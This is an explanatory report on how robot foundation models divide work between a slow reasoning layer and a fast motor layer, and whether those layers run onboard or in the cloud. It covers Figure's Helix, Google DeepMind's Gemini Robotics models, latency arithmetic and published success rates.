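# Split onboard and cloud reasoning in robot foundation models

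## Fast and slow layers, and the three places they can run

A robot foundation model is a large neural network, trained on broad data, that can direct a robot through many tasks. Conventional factory robots repeat movements that engineers programmed in advance, but a robot with a foundation model can take an instruction in ordinary words and attempt it with objects that were not in its training data. Many such robots now run on two neural networks. A large one interprets the scene and works out what to do next a few times a second, and a small one moves the motors tens or hundreds of times a second. Either network can run inside the robot, on a machine nearby or in a distant data centre. *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that companies disagree about which arrangement is best and have chosen different ones.

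### From camera image to movement

The central component is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot movements. It is usually built from a vision-language model, a network trained on huge collections of pictures and text to describe scenes and answer questions about them. This earlier training helps a VLA connect the word "cup" with a cup of an unfamiliar shape. Early VLAs such as RT-2, from 2023, wrote out movements as if they were words in a sentence. Several later ones output continuous numbers instead, according to *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* by Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026). These numbers are targets, such as where the wrist should be or how far a finger should bend. Some VLAs also take in readings from the robot's own body.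 *Helix*, Figure's announcement of a humanoid control system of the same name, lists wrist pose and finger positions among the inputs.

A ten-second delay doesn't make a chatbot's answer any worse, but it is a problem for a robot because the scene will have changed by the time the robot moves.

A humanoid robot has little time to correct its balance. When standing, it can be modelled as a rigid stick with its mass one metre above the ankles. For small angles the lean θ obeys θ″ = (g/h)θ, where g is gravitational acceleration and h is the height of the mass, so a lean that starts from rest grows as θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t√(g/h)). One degree becomes about 1.05 degrees after a tenth of a second, 2.5 after half a second and more than 11 after a full second. If software corrects the lean every few milliseconds, the lean barely grows between corrections, but at one correction a second the robot is already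 falling.

Grasping also needs frequent updates. At eight updates a second, a hand moving at half a metre per second covers about 6 centimetres between updates, which is most of the width of a cup. At 200 updates a second, it covers 2.5 millimetres. The robot's own motion makes grasping harder, because turning the head or torso changes both what the cameras see and what the arms can reach. Figure says the resulting feedback loops have historically caused instability, and treats 200 updates a second as necessary for smooth upper-body movement.

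Large models cannot easily run that fast on a battery. A network with 7 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the model) takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the processor has to read all of them at least once per run. At 200 runs a second, it has to read 2.8 terabytes every second, in addition to doing the arithmetic. A network of 80 million parameters, the size of Helix's small one, needs 32 gigabytes a second. A data-centre processor can handle 2.8 terabytes a second, but it draws more than a kilowatt, while Chiam and colleagues estimate that a humanoid's onboard computer draws 40 to 130 watts.

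One way to deal with the shortage is to run the large network less often and use a small one in between. Another is to leave the large network as it is and run it on a machine with wall power. These are separate ideas, but they are easy to confuse because they address the same problem and some robots use both.

### Clearing a cup from a table

Suppose a robot with two layers receives the instruction to clear the cup from the table.

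The slow layer is the larger model, which interprets the scene and sets goals or steps up to about ten times a second. It uses the camera image and the instruction to pick out the cup among the plates, identify it as half full, and set a first step, which is to grasp the cup and keep it upright. In the first generation of Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models, this layer revised its plan every 250 milliseconds, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast page *Gemini Robotics*. Google DeepMind uses the term "embodied reasoning model" for a slow-layer model that plans steps and calls a VLA to carry them out. Humanoids on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany have used such a pair to sort car parts, with a reasoning model following the workflow and an action model controlling their arms and hands, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026).

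The fast layer is the smaller model, which turns goals and current sensor data into motor targets tens to hundreds of times a second. It moves the hand to the cup, corrects the approach as the camera view changes, and closes the fingers, without needing to work out why the cup should be moved.

Designs differ in how they pass the goal from one layer to the other. Some use plain language. Google DeepMind (2025) described its reasoning model of that year as giving the VLA a natural-language instruction for each step, such as "pick up the white cup". The 2026 successor also outputs text, according to its model card (Google DeepMind, 2026). Other designs, including Helix, use a latent vector, which is a list of numbers that one network passes to another and that can't be read as words. An engineer who wants to know why the robot took the wrong cup can read a log of sentences directly, but needs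 another tool to interpret a log of latent vectors.

A model does not need to run again for every small movement. One run can produce an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements, such as the next half-second of the reach as 25 successive hand positions. Some chunks are longer. In a test of Nvidia's DreamZero, which generates video of the expected future and derives movements from it, Chiam and colleagues reported 1.6 seconds of motion from each run. Chunks give the model more time between runs, but the movements in a chunk do not adjust to changes in the scene. If someone slides the cup ten centimetres to the left just after the chunk begins, the hand keeps moving to where the cup used to be unless another part of the system corrects it.

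That gap between the scene as observed and the scene as it now is has a measure. Staleness is the age of the observation on which the information now steering the robot was based. Peng and colleagues express it in steps of the control loop. In simplified form, the movement at step t is

a_t = g(h_{t−k}, o_t)

where g is the fast layer, o_t is the current camera image, and h_{t−k} is the slow layer's output from an image k steps old. The slow layer's contribution is therefore k steps stale, while the local image is fresh.

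Suppose a slow layer runs on a server and takes 150 milliseconds per run, and the round-trip time (the time for a message to reach the server and the reply to return) is 50 milliseconds. The goal is then 200 milliseconds old when it reaches the robot. If the robot sends the next image only when the reply arrives, that goal keeps steering the hand for another 200 milliseconds, so it is 400 milliseconds old when a new one replaces it. Moving the same model onboard, if the robot's computer could run it as fast, would cut the range to between 150 and 300 milliseconds. Staleness comes partly from having a slow layer at all, which is why Figure trains Helix with a deliberate time offset between its two layers, although no network lies between them.

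The effect of a delay depends on which information is out of date. After 400 milliseconds, "pick up the white cup" is almost certainly still the right goal, but the cup's exact position may be out of date. This is the main argument for having the slow layer handle the task and the fast layer find the cup in the current image.

Below both models there is usually a safety controller, which is conventional onboard software or circuitry that limits force and speed or stops the robot, whatever the models output. If the fast layer's targets would crush the cup, or the arm touches someone's wrist, the controller caps the force or halts the motors. It cannot detect that the cup holds hot tea and that a toddler is standing under the edge of the table. Semantic safety means recognising danger from the meaning of an instruction or situation, rather than from forces or distances. Google DeepMind's *Gemini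 Robotics On Device Model Card* recommends both kinds of protection around a VLA, with an embodied reasoning model for semantic safety and hardware-specific low-level controllers for collisions and force.

Finally, the connection may drop while the cup is in the air. The fallback is what the robot is designed to do when a layer or the connection stops responding. It might hold still, put the cup down, or finish the movements it already has. Some of these options are better than others when the cup is half full.

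### How many layers, and where each one runs

A model can run in three places. Onboard means in the robot itself. A local server is a nearby machine, in the same house or factory; for one such arrangement Chiam and colleagues assumed a round-trip time of 10 milliseconds. The cloud is a distant data centre. (The industry word "edge" is slippery. Peng and colleagues use it for the robot's own computer, while other writers use it for a machine close by.)

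The number of layers in a system does not determine where they run. A single model can run onboard or on a server, and so can both layers of a two-layer system. A two-layer system can also be split, with the slow layer on a server and the fast layer on the robot.

| | Onboard | Split | Off the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model from camera to movement | Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 (Google DeepMind) | Not applicable | π0.7 (Physical Intelligence): policy on a server |
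| Two layers | Helix (Figure) | CloudEdgeVLA (research system) | Gemini Robotics 2.5 with its reasoning model (Google DeepMind): cloud |

The evidence for the onboard placements comes from the developers' own statements. Figure states that Helix runs entirely on low-power processors in the robot, so its slow layer runs onboard too, without the cloud. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* describes that model as a VLA for robots that must work without network latency or an internet connection. A developer can also add a reasoning model above the VLA, which would give the system a second layer while the VLA stays onboard.

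The evidence for the server placements is more indirect. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest VLA on 10 November. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, which summarises a report by the technology site Ars Technica, says the model runs on cloud servers and that this adds latency. Google DeepMind (2026) offers its embodied reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, through Google AI Studio, an online service. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 has 5 billion parameters. Chiam and colleagues report that its policy (the network that turns observations into movements) runs off the robot on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor. An H100 can be in a nearby rack or a distant data centre, so π0.7 counts here as a server system, not specifically a cloud one.

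Peng and colleagues' CloudEdgeVLA keeps a large model on the server and a lightweight vision encoder and action module on the robot. Chiam and colleagues expect a similar split in commercial designs from the biggest model builders, including Nvidia and Google DeepMind, with heavy reasoning on cloud processors and a small model on the robot for low-level control and safety. They reason that planning can tolerate a wireless link's delay and the variation in that delay, but a control loop running at hundreds of updates a second cannot. Action chunks largely reconcile this limit with running a VLA in the cloud, because the robot has movements to carry out while it waits for the next reply, and onboard electronics track them at full speed.

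A buyer can't infer from the term "VLA" how many layers a robot has or whether it needs the internet, because developers use the term differently. Figure uses it for both layers of Helix together. Google DeepMind uses it for the model that produces the movements and has a separate name for the planner. In CloudEdgeVLA, the large model on the server is the "VLA backbone" and the part on the robot is an "action head".

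### Two borrowed ideas

In the 2010s, before the models that now depend on remote computation existed, cloud robotics researchers proposed moving computationally demanding perception and planning onto remote machines; Peng and colleagues cite work by Kehoe and colleagues from 2015 and by Wan and colleagues from 2016. Researchers also knew the drawbacks before the first VLAs. A 2019 paper by Chinchali and colleagues dealt with the delay, jitter (variation in the delay) and lost messages that a robot faces when its controller is remote.

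The layered designs had a different origin. In 2023, MResT combined a slowly refreshed, broad view of the scene with local sensing at a high rate. DP-VLA and HiRT then paired a slow vision-language model for interpretation with a fast network for movement. All three designs have a slow part and a fast part, but this difference in speed doesn't require the two networks to run on different machines.

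The popular label for such pairs, "System 1, System 2", comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* contrasted quick, automatic judgement with slow, effortful reasoning. Figure uses it for two networks inside one robot, while Peng and colleagues use it for a pair with System 2 in the cloud, so the label, like the term VLA, doesn't specify where the layers run. The analogy is also imperfect. Kahneman's System 2 can catch an impulse from System 1 and overrule it, but in a design like Helix the fast layer produces the motor targets, and the slow layer can influence them only by changing the goal it passes down, several times a second at most.

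The owner of a robot that clears tables may therefore ask which layer decides what the robot does, when the slow layer sets the goal, the fast layer produces the movement, and a safety controller can stop it. The owner may also ask what the robot can still do offline, without the servers of the company that sells it or runs its models.

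## Helix: two layers that both run on the robot

Figure, a robot maker in San Jose, California, announced Helix in February 2025 as a control system for a humanoid's upper body. Both of its layers run on the robot. Figure has since released Helix 02 and Helix 2.5, but the first version is the easiest to analyze because the company published the size and speed of each layer.

### One vector, about 25 commands

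The slow layer, which Figure calls System 2, is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. Figure built it from an open-weight model that it has not named. Its inputs are a camera image, the positions of the wrists and fingers, and the instruction. Seven to nine times a second, it condenses them into a single latent vector and writes it to memory that both layers share.

The fast layer, System 1, is a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with 80 million parameters. On each run it takes the newest vector, the latest image and the latest readings from the body. A small vision network first turns the image into a sequence of features, and the vector, which carries the goal, joins that sequence as an extra item before it enters the transformer. System 1 produces 200 commands a second, each with 35 degrees of freedom covering the wrists, the bend and spread of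 each finger, the torso and the direction of the head.

Each layer runs on its own embedded GPU, a low-power version of the processors that run AI models in data centres, so neither has to wait for the other. If they shared a processor, it would have to run the fast layer every 5 milliseconds while still running the large model.

When the slow layer runs eight times a second, it produces a new vector every 125 milliseconds. The fast layer issues a command every 5 milliseconds, so each vector steers about 25 successive commands (about 22 at nine runs a second and about 29 at seven). The fast layer keeps the same goal for all of these commands but computes each one separately from the newest data it has, so they are not an action chunk.

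Figure does not say how long one run of the slow layer takes. If each run starts as soon as the previous one ends, the vector's information is 125 to 250 milliseconds old while the fast layer is using it. The fast layer has newer images of its own, but it may not get a new one for each of its 200 commands a second. A camera running at 60 frames a second, for example, would supply a new image for roughly every third command, and only the body readings could change in between.

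The slow layer runs 8 times a second, so it has to read 112 gigabytes of parameters a second. Together, the two layers read about a twentieth of what the large model alone would have to read if it ran 200 times a second.

Along with movements, the fast layer outputs an estimate of the percentage of the task that is complete. Helix uses this estimate to predict when to stop. The estimate also makes it easier to string several tasks together. Figure does not say what the fast layer does if the slow one stops writing new vectors.

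### Training both layers together

Figure trained Helix on about 500 hours of teleoperation, in which people control robots remotely and the robots record what they see and do. Figure says this is less than 5 percent of the size of earlier VLA datasets. It used a separate vision-language model to label each clip with the instruction that would have led to the movement in it.

During training, Helix predicts the operator's movement at each recorded moment, and the training procedure adjusts both layers to reduce the error. The slow layer, f, has parameters θ and computes its vector from an older image and the instruction c, so h_{t−k} = f_θ(o_{t−k}, c). The fast layer then turns this vector and the current image into the movement a_t. If L is the error, the chain rule gives the correction for the slow layer:

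∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂a_t) · (∂a_t/∂h_{t−k}) · (∂h_{t−k}/∂θ)

The first factor is how the error changes with the movement, the second how the movement changes with the vector, and the third how the vector changes with the slow layer's parameters. If the predicted grasp is two centimetres too far left, the correction passes back through the fast layer to the vector, and then into the 7-billion-parameter model. Nobody specifies what any number in the vector should mean. Training produces whatever encoding leads to the right movements, so the vector is hard for people to read or check.

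Every image in a recording is available at once, but on the robot the slow layer lags behind the fast one. Figure reproduces this lag in training by feeding the slow layer older images, with a time offset that matches the difference in delay between the two layers. If the offset were 125 milliseconds, k would be 25 steps. The fast layer therefore learns from the start to combine a slightly old goal with a current view.

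This method suits a short, steady delay. If the slow layer ran on a server, the delay would be longer and would vary with the connection, so the fast layer would receive older vectors than those used in its training. Helix would probably need retraining to work well as a split system.

Figure reported that robots running one set of weights could pick up household objects, open drawers and refrigerators, and work in a pair to put groceries away. When asked for "the desert item", a robot picked up a toy cactus. The slow layer supplied the link between a cactus and a desert, which it had learned in its earlier training on internet data. The company also said that its robots handled thousands of unfamiliar objects, but it did not say how often they failed. It also did not compare Helix with a one-layer model, or with versions trained without the offset or without corrections passing between the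 layers. The demonstrations show that the combination can work, but not how much each part of the design helps.

### A third layer for balance

The first Helix did not control the legs. Adding leg control is difficult because lifting an object shifts the robot's balance, and taking a step changes what its arms can reach. Engineers have usually written separate controllers for walking and handling objects, so a robot walks, stops and steadies itself before reaching.

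Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, from 2026, describes a system that controls the whole body at once. Figure kept the two existing layers and added a third, System 0, beneath them. System 0 is a network of only 10 million parameters that runs 1,000 times a second. It receives the state of every joint and the motion of the body as a whole, and outputs commands for the individual motors that move the joints. The fast layer still runs 200 times a second, but now outputs a set of targets for every joint from the legs to the fingers. System 0 runs five times for each set. If the slow layer still runs at about 8 times a second, which Figure doesn't state, each latent vector now spans about 125 commands to each motor.

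Figure trained System 0 to move by imitating people. It converted more than 1,000 hours of human motion data to fit the robot's joints, then trained the network by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score) in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments. It varied the conditions between simulations so that the network would also work on real robots, which never match a simulation exactly. According to Figure, System 0 replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

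Figure says System 0 keeps movements safe as well as stable, but it is a trained network, not a safety controller. Figure does not mention a separate safety controller in the Helix 02 announcement.

The fast layer now also takes input from cameras in the palms, which help when a hand blocks the view from the head, and from fingertip sensors that detect forces as small as three grams. The slow layer can set broader goals, such as walking to the dishwasher and opening it, without specifying footsteps.

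In the main demonstration, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen in four minutes and 61 actions, at one point closing a drawer with its hip. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* pointed out that Figure gave no error rate or number of attempts, that the dishes were plastic, and that the robot's performance in a different kitchen was unknown.

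The unreported number of attempts matters a great deal for a task this long. If all 61 actions had to succeed the first time, a robot with 99 percent reliability per action would finish about 54 percent of its runs, and one with 95 percent reliability would finish about 4 percent. Either robot could produce one successful video, given enough takes. Helix 02 can recover from some mistakes, so its completion rate depends less strictly on per-action reliability than this calculation assumes.

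Figure has also shown longer and more complicated work. In Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two robots tidy a bedroom in two minutes. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports a logistics operation that ran for 200 hours. But Helix 02 depended on data Figure had collected in the same places where the robots would work, which would be a serious obstacle to selling robots for ordinary homes.

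### Helix 2.5 in unfamiliar homes

Figure tried to remove that obstacle in its next version. On 17 September 2026 the company's chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its robots to work there without new training. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reproduces the counts from Figure's chart, which compares two sets of policies with the same architecture and task data. One set started from random weights, and the other from a model that Figure had trained on Index, its collection of videos of people doing everyday activities.

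| Task | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Put 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Make a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

This is much better evidence than a single video. Figure gave no credit for partly finished tasks and counted a run as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. Under those rules, the 40 percent success rate on the toy task looks less poor. If a robot had to put away 14 toys and had the same independent chance of success with each, that chance would be about 94 percent. The robots were not quick, however. The rules allowed them up to a minute for each toy and three minutes for each towel.

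Figure calls the result "zero-shot", meaning that the homes and objects were new, but it had fine-tuned a separate version of the model for each of the three chores, using data from other locations. The first Helix used one set of weights for everything. Fox (2026) reports in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* that Helix 2.5 needed half as much task-specific data as Helix 02 did for a comparable behaviour.

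Helix 02, like the first Helix, began from a pretrained vision-language model, but Figure trained Helix 2.5 from random weights on Index alone. The published trials don't show how this affected the model's understanding of language, because a robot with a separate set of weights for folding towels doesn't have to work out what a phrase like "desert item" means.

It is also unclear whether Helix 2.5 keeps the three layers of Helix 02. 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, covers the training and trials but gives no layer sizes, update rates or processors. It reports that Figure trained four models of equal size on increasing portions of Index, with the largest portion eight times the smallest. The error in predicting the robot's next movement fell steadily with each doubling of the data. This gives some reason to expect further improvement from more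 data, although the experiment did not measure whether robots finished chores.

Koetsier's *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Adcock told employees about a newer model he called "baby AGI", meaning an early form of general intelligence for robots. Koetsier's summary does not describe the model's architecture. Later that month Adcock posted a 41-second clip in which a robot picks up an apple, a person moves the table, and the robot finds the apple again. Dir.bg's *Figure отговори на критиките на Мъск с 41-секунден тест на хуманоиден робот* noted that the clip answers a specific criticism by Elon Musk but does not prove that the robot can handle any unfamiliar task. In early December, Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026) still listed Helix 3 as forthcoming and reported that nobody outside Figure had independently tested any of its home demonstrations.

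### Where Helix still needs a network

The main evidence that later versions of Helix work without a server is Figure's current Helix page, which states that perception, movement and reasoning all run "on board and in real time". The Helix 02 announcement refers to "onboard sensors". This is weaker evidence because a robot could send images from its own cameras to a remote computer. A demonstration with the wireless link switched off would show whether the robot needs a server, but Figure describes none in its announcements of Helix and Helix 02.

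Although Helix runs onboard, the robot still depends on data centres for training. Figure first tried to buy training data, but suppliers could not provide enough variety or quality, so it built an app to collect data directly from people, according to *Introducing Index*. Koetsier reports that by November, 210,000 people in 112 countries were uploading videos each week. Figure has also committed an initial $3.5 billion to AI infrastructure, according to Fox.

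Sacra's *Figure's Helix Threatens Model Layer*, a piece of investor research, reports that Figure updates deployed robots over the air and uses data from homes and from its work at BMW to improve control, but it does not give the terms for either. Neither activity has to happen while the robot is moving, so a robot could clear a table offline and exchange data and software when it next connected.

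It is harder to tell whether the speech recognition model runs on the robot or on a server. Figure lists an improved audio system for "voice reasoning" in its announcement of Figure 03, the robot that runs the newer versions of Helix, but that does not establish where the model runs. If it runs on a server, a robot that lost its connection could finish clearing the table but might not understand a spoken request to stop.

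## Gemini Robotics: models in the cloud and a version for the robot

Unlike Helix, Google DeepMind's first Gemini Robotics model did most of its computing in the cloud, with only a small component on the robot. It was released in March 2025, a month after Helix. The company has since added a separate planner and a smaller VLA that runs without a network connection. Because the models run in different places, a figure for one often doesn't apply to another, even though they share a name.

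### A VLA in two pieces

*Gemini Robotics: Bringing AI into the Physical World* (2025), a technical report by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, describes the first design. The VLA has a larger backbone, which runs in the cloud and receives the camera images and the instruction, and a smaller action decoder, which runs on the robot's computer and helps turn the backbone's output into action chunks. The model is therefore a split system, like CloudEdgeVLA, although Google DeepMind treats the two components as a single model.

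The backbone is a distilled version of Gemini Robotics-ER, the company's first embodied reasoning model. In distillation, a smaller network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. The team cut the backbone's response time from seconds to under 160 milliseconds. With the decoder included, about 250 milliseconds pass between a camera image and the action chunk based on it. The Cognitive Revolution reports a new plan every 250 milliseconds, but that figure appears to be this delay, not the interval between plans. The robot still moves at 50 Hz, or 50 movements a second, because each chunk contains several movements. These figures describe the system with its backbone in the cloud, although some press accounts attribute them to the later On-Device model.

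The figures also imply a minimum chunk length. At 50 Hz, each movement lasts 20 milliseconds. If the robot sends a new image whenever a chunk arrives, and the next chunk takes 250 milliseconds to come, each chunk needs at least 13 movements to fill the wait. The first of those movements would be based on an image 250 milliseconds old, and the last on an image almost half a second old. The team says the decoder compensates for the backbone's delay but doesn't explain how. If the decoder also uses newer readings from the robot, as Helix's fast layer does, the movements would be less out of date.

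Gemini Robotics could do delicate work despite the delay. On 20 tasks from its training data, without fine-tuning, it succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on half of them. The team compared it with two other models trained on the same data, both running on a workstation beside the robot. Only Gemini Robotics wrapped a wire around a pair of headphones or opened a plastic folder at least once. The local models did worse even though they didn't have to wait for a data centre to respond, but they also differed from Gemini Robotics in design and earlier training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using the cloud.

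In the same report, the team tried controlling a robot with the reasoning model alone. Gemini Robotics-ER received images and a list of available commands, and wrote code to move the grippers. In simulation it succeeded in 53 percent of attempts, about twice the rate of the general-purpose Gemini 2.0 Flash. On a real two-armed robot it averaged 25 percent over three tasks and never folded a dress. When the team put ten demonstrations in the prompt, the average rose to 65 percent and dress folding to 56 percent. The model could identify the dress and plan the folds, but it still often failed to fold it, which the team attributed mostly to imprecise grasps.

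### A planner that calls the VLA as a tool

Version 1.5, from September 2025, divided the work between two complete models. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the team's report, describes the embodied reasoning model as the "orchestrator". This model plans the steps, tracks progress, and calls the VLA the way a chatbot calls a web search.

The report uses the example of packing a suitcase for London. The first two rows below follow that example, and the last two fill in how the loop would continue.

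| Stage | Model at work | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Reasoning model | The request, camera images and, with the user's permission, a travel itinerary and weather forecast | Steps in words, such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage" |
| Move | VLA | One of those steps and the current images | Movements of the arms and hands |
| Check | Reasoning model | New images of the wardrobe and suitcase | A judgement on whether the jacket is in the suitcase |
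| Continue | Reasoning model | That judgement and the rest of the plan | The next step, or a new attempt if the jacket is still on its hanger |

The VLA can do some planning of its own. Before it moves, it can write out steps that each take a few seconds, such as taking the jacket from the wardrobe, and then simple motions such as closing the gripper. In one run, a humanoid was packing objects into a bag when a water bottle slipped from its right hand and landed near its left. The VLA next wrote an instruction to pick up the bottle with the left hand, and the robot recovered without a new plan from the orchestrator.

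Checking progress is difficult because the answer can arrive too late. If the reasoning model is slow to detect that the jacket is packed, the VLA may keep trying to pack it. The team tested the effect of this delay on recordings of real robots, querying models five times a second and simulating the wait before each reply. It judged each frame by the most recent answer that had arrived, so a model that was right about an old image could be wrong about the current one. The team found that many models took too long to be useful in real time.

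To measure what the planner adds, the team set eight long tasks for a two-armed ALOHA robot and a pair of Franka arms. Some tasks required a web search, and others required the robot to remember how a desk had looked and restore it. The VLA alone, with its written reasoning switched on, reached a progress score of at most 44 percent, but with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as planner it often scored close to 80 percent. Unlike Figure's counts in its rented homes, progress scores give credit for partly finished work, so a score of 80 percent does not mean that the robot finished 80 percent of its tasks.

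The choice of planner also affected how often subtasks failed. With the same VLA, 44.5 percent of subtasks failed when the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash was the planner, compared with 22 percent for ER 1.5. Most of the difference came from wrong plans or instructions, which fell from 25.5 to 9 percent. Mistakes about when a step had finished fell from 6 to 4 percent. Failures by the VLA itself fell from 13 to 9 percent even though the VLA had not changed, perhaps because better instructions are easier to carry out.

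Because the two models communicate in words, Google DeepMind can in principle improve one without retraining the other. This is harder in Helix, because its two layers learned to communicate in a code that only they use. In April 2026, *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) announced an update to the reasoning model, aimed at jobs such as navigating a complex facility and reading the needle on a pressure gauge.

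### From table-tops to the whole body

The early Gemini Robotics models controlled only the upper body of a humanoid, for work at a table. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), a post of 30 July 2026 by Google DeepMind's head of robotics, introduced a VLA that also controls the legs. In her example, Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid walks to a table, picks up a watering can, carries it to some shelves and puts it in a green bin at the bottom. Parada does not explain where the VLA runs or what keeps the robot balanced while the VLA computes the next movements.

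According to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the same VLA weights controlled both Apollo 2, with two kinds of hand, and a two-armed Franka robot with a gripper. With a five-fingered hand that has 22 degrees of freedom, Apollo 2 could tie knots and seal a ziplock bag. However, The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* noted that the company's own figures showed slow, clumsy performance on the most intricate tasks, and Parada acknowledged that the robots needed to move faster.

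The new planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, handles jobs that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. It can divide a job among different types of robots and call for a stop when a person comes too close. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) stressed that a robot must time its decisions to match events around it. Version 1.5 had difficulty with this because its progress checks came late. SiliconANGLE reported that ER 2 can also use outside services such as Google Search. A robot needs an internet connection for any task that depends on these services, wherever the planner runs.

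### Sorting car parts with version 2.5

Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed less than four months later. Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, from serving food with tongs to moving liquid with a pipette. Success rates were 30 to 100 percent higher than the previous version's, depending on the task, and the robots worked 20 to 30 percent faster. If these are relative gains, a robot that had succeeded at a task 40 percent of the time would now succeed 52 to 80 percent of the time. Infobae reported that robots could learn new tasks in weeks instead of months, partly through a shared model of touch trained on 5,000 hours of handling objects.

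The trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines is the best evidence so far that the system can do paid work. Apollo 2 robots did kitting, which means gathering the parts for each car in the order workers will need them. They took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in trays, filling gaps in the trays without help. They succeeded 96 percent of the time in what the company calls a pilot, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026).

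The press accounts don't specify what counted as one success, so the 96 percent figure could mean different things for a factory. If a success was a complete tray, one tray in 25 needed attention. If it was a single bracket, and a tray held ten, only about 66 percent of trays would be right without a correction (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). The figure is also for a model that had additional training for the job. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, credited a few weeks of this training with large improvements and said that little performance was lost in the move to the factory.

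Kanishka Rao, a director at Google DeepMind, said that gaining the last few percent would be difficult, and Parada said that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy at one job and competence at many, according to UA.News. A carmaker may prefer accuracy at one job, while a household probably needs a robot that can do many.

According to the UA.News summary of the Ars Technica report, version 2.5 runs in the cloud, but the summary does not give the resulting delay. The 250 milliseconds measured for the first model may not apply, because the VLA has changed several times since. The summary also does not mention whether a small decoder still runs on the robot. The robots at Mercedes-Benz probably used the cloud version, in which case their work depended on a connection from the factory to a data centre. The published accounts of the trial do not mention any interruption to that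 connection, whether accidental or as a test.

The slow layer may also be shifting from specialised models to a general-purpose one. In October, *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) showed Google's general-purpose model Argon controlling a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot. Argon built a simulated pedal bin to practise throwing away soda cans before using the real one. It scored 87 percent on ERQA, a set of 400 multiple-choice questions about physical scenes. The best Gemini model in the March 2025 report scored 54.8 percent when prompted to reason in writing. Infobae describes Argon as supervising the robot's decisions in the 2.5 system, a job Google DeepMind previously built specialised models to do. Argon also generated thousands of simulated trials from recordings of real scenes to train the VLA, but it does this before the robot starts work.

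### How close On-Device comes to the flagship

Google DeepMind announced a version for robots without a connection much earlier, on 24 June 2025 (Parada, 2025, *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*). The whole VLA runs locally, including the part that the March model kept in the cloud. It is based on Gemma, Google's family of smaller models. It takes in text, images and readings from the robot's body, and outputs movements as numbers.

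Parada compared it with the cloud-backed Gemini Robotics, the flagship at the time, and with the best earlier model that could run locally. The values below are approximate success rates from her charts.

| Test | Flagship | On-Device | Best earlier local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to scenes, instructions or movements (nine tasks) | 60–75% | 52–74% | 11–36% |
| Seven new tasks, after fewer than 100 examples | 80% | 68% | 53% |

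Google DeepMind's model card describes On-Device as performing "similarly" to the flagship on generalisation and instruction following. That is fair for the first row, at least near the top of the range, though the flagship also came first in both the easy and the hard tests of instruction following. It would be too generous for the second row, where On-Device failed 1.6 times as often as the flagship (32 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent).

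The gap between the flagship model and On-Device grew when the flagship improved. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reported that the newer VLA clearly outperformed On-Device on all three types of robot in tests of new scenes, instructions, movements and tasks. The team cautioned that the comparison was not like-for-like. On-Device was older, had less training data and needed a separate version for each robot, while a single version of the 1.5 model controlled all three. The results therefore don't measure how much performance a developer loses just by running the model locally.

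In *CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth et al., 2026), researchers at Berkeley, Google DeepMind and Nvidia tested On-Device on a robot that is harder to control, a Unitree G1 humanoid that had to balance while it worked. They fine-tuned the model on two hours of demonstrations for each task and ran 100 trials of each. The robot packed an object into a box in 93 percent of trials, inserted a bottle into a cup carrier in 70 percent, and passed a plate from one hand to the other in 53 percent. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, whose weights are public, succeeded in 59, 50 and 5 percent after training on the same demonstrations. The two models differ in both size and design, so the result doesn't show which difference caused the gap.

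The researchers then had the robot learn from its own attempts. A separate model scored each attempt, and a program labelled each action chunk as better or worse than others that started from a similar position. After two rounds of this training, On-Device reached 100, 98 and 96 percent. The improvement is large, but the tests used only five to ten fixed arrangements of objects per task, and the training data included attempts at those same arrangements. The final scores therefore don't show how well the robot would handle new arrangements.

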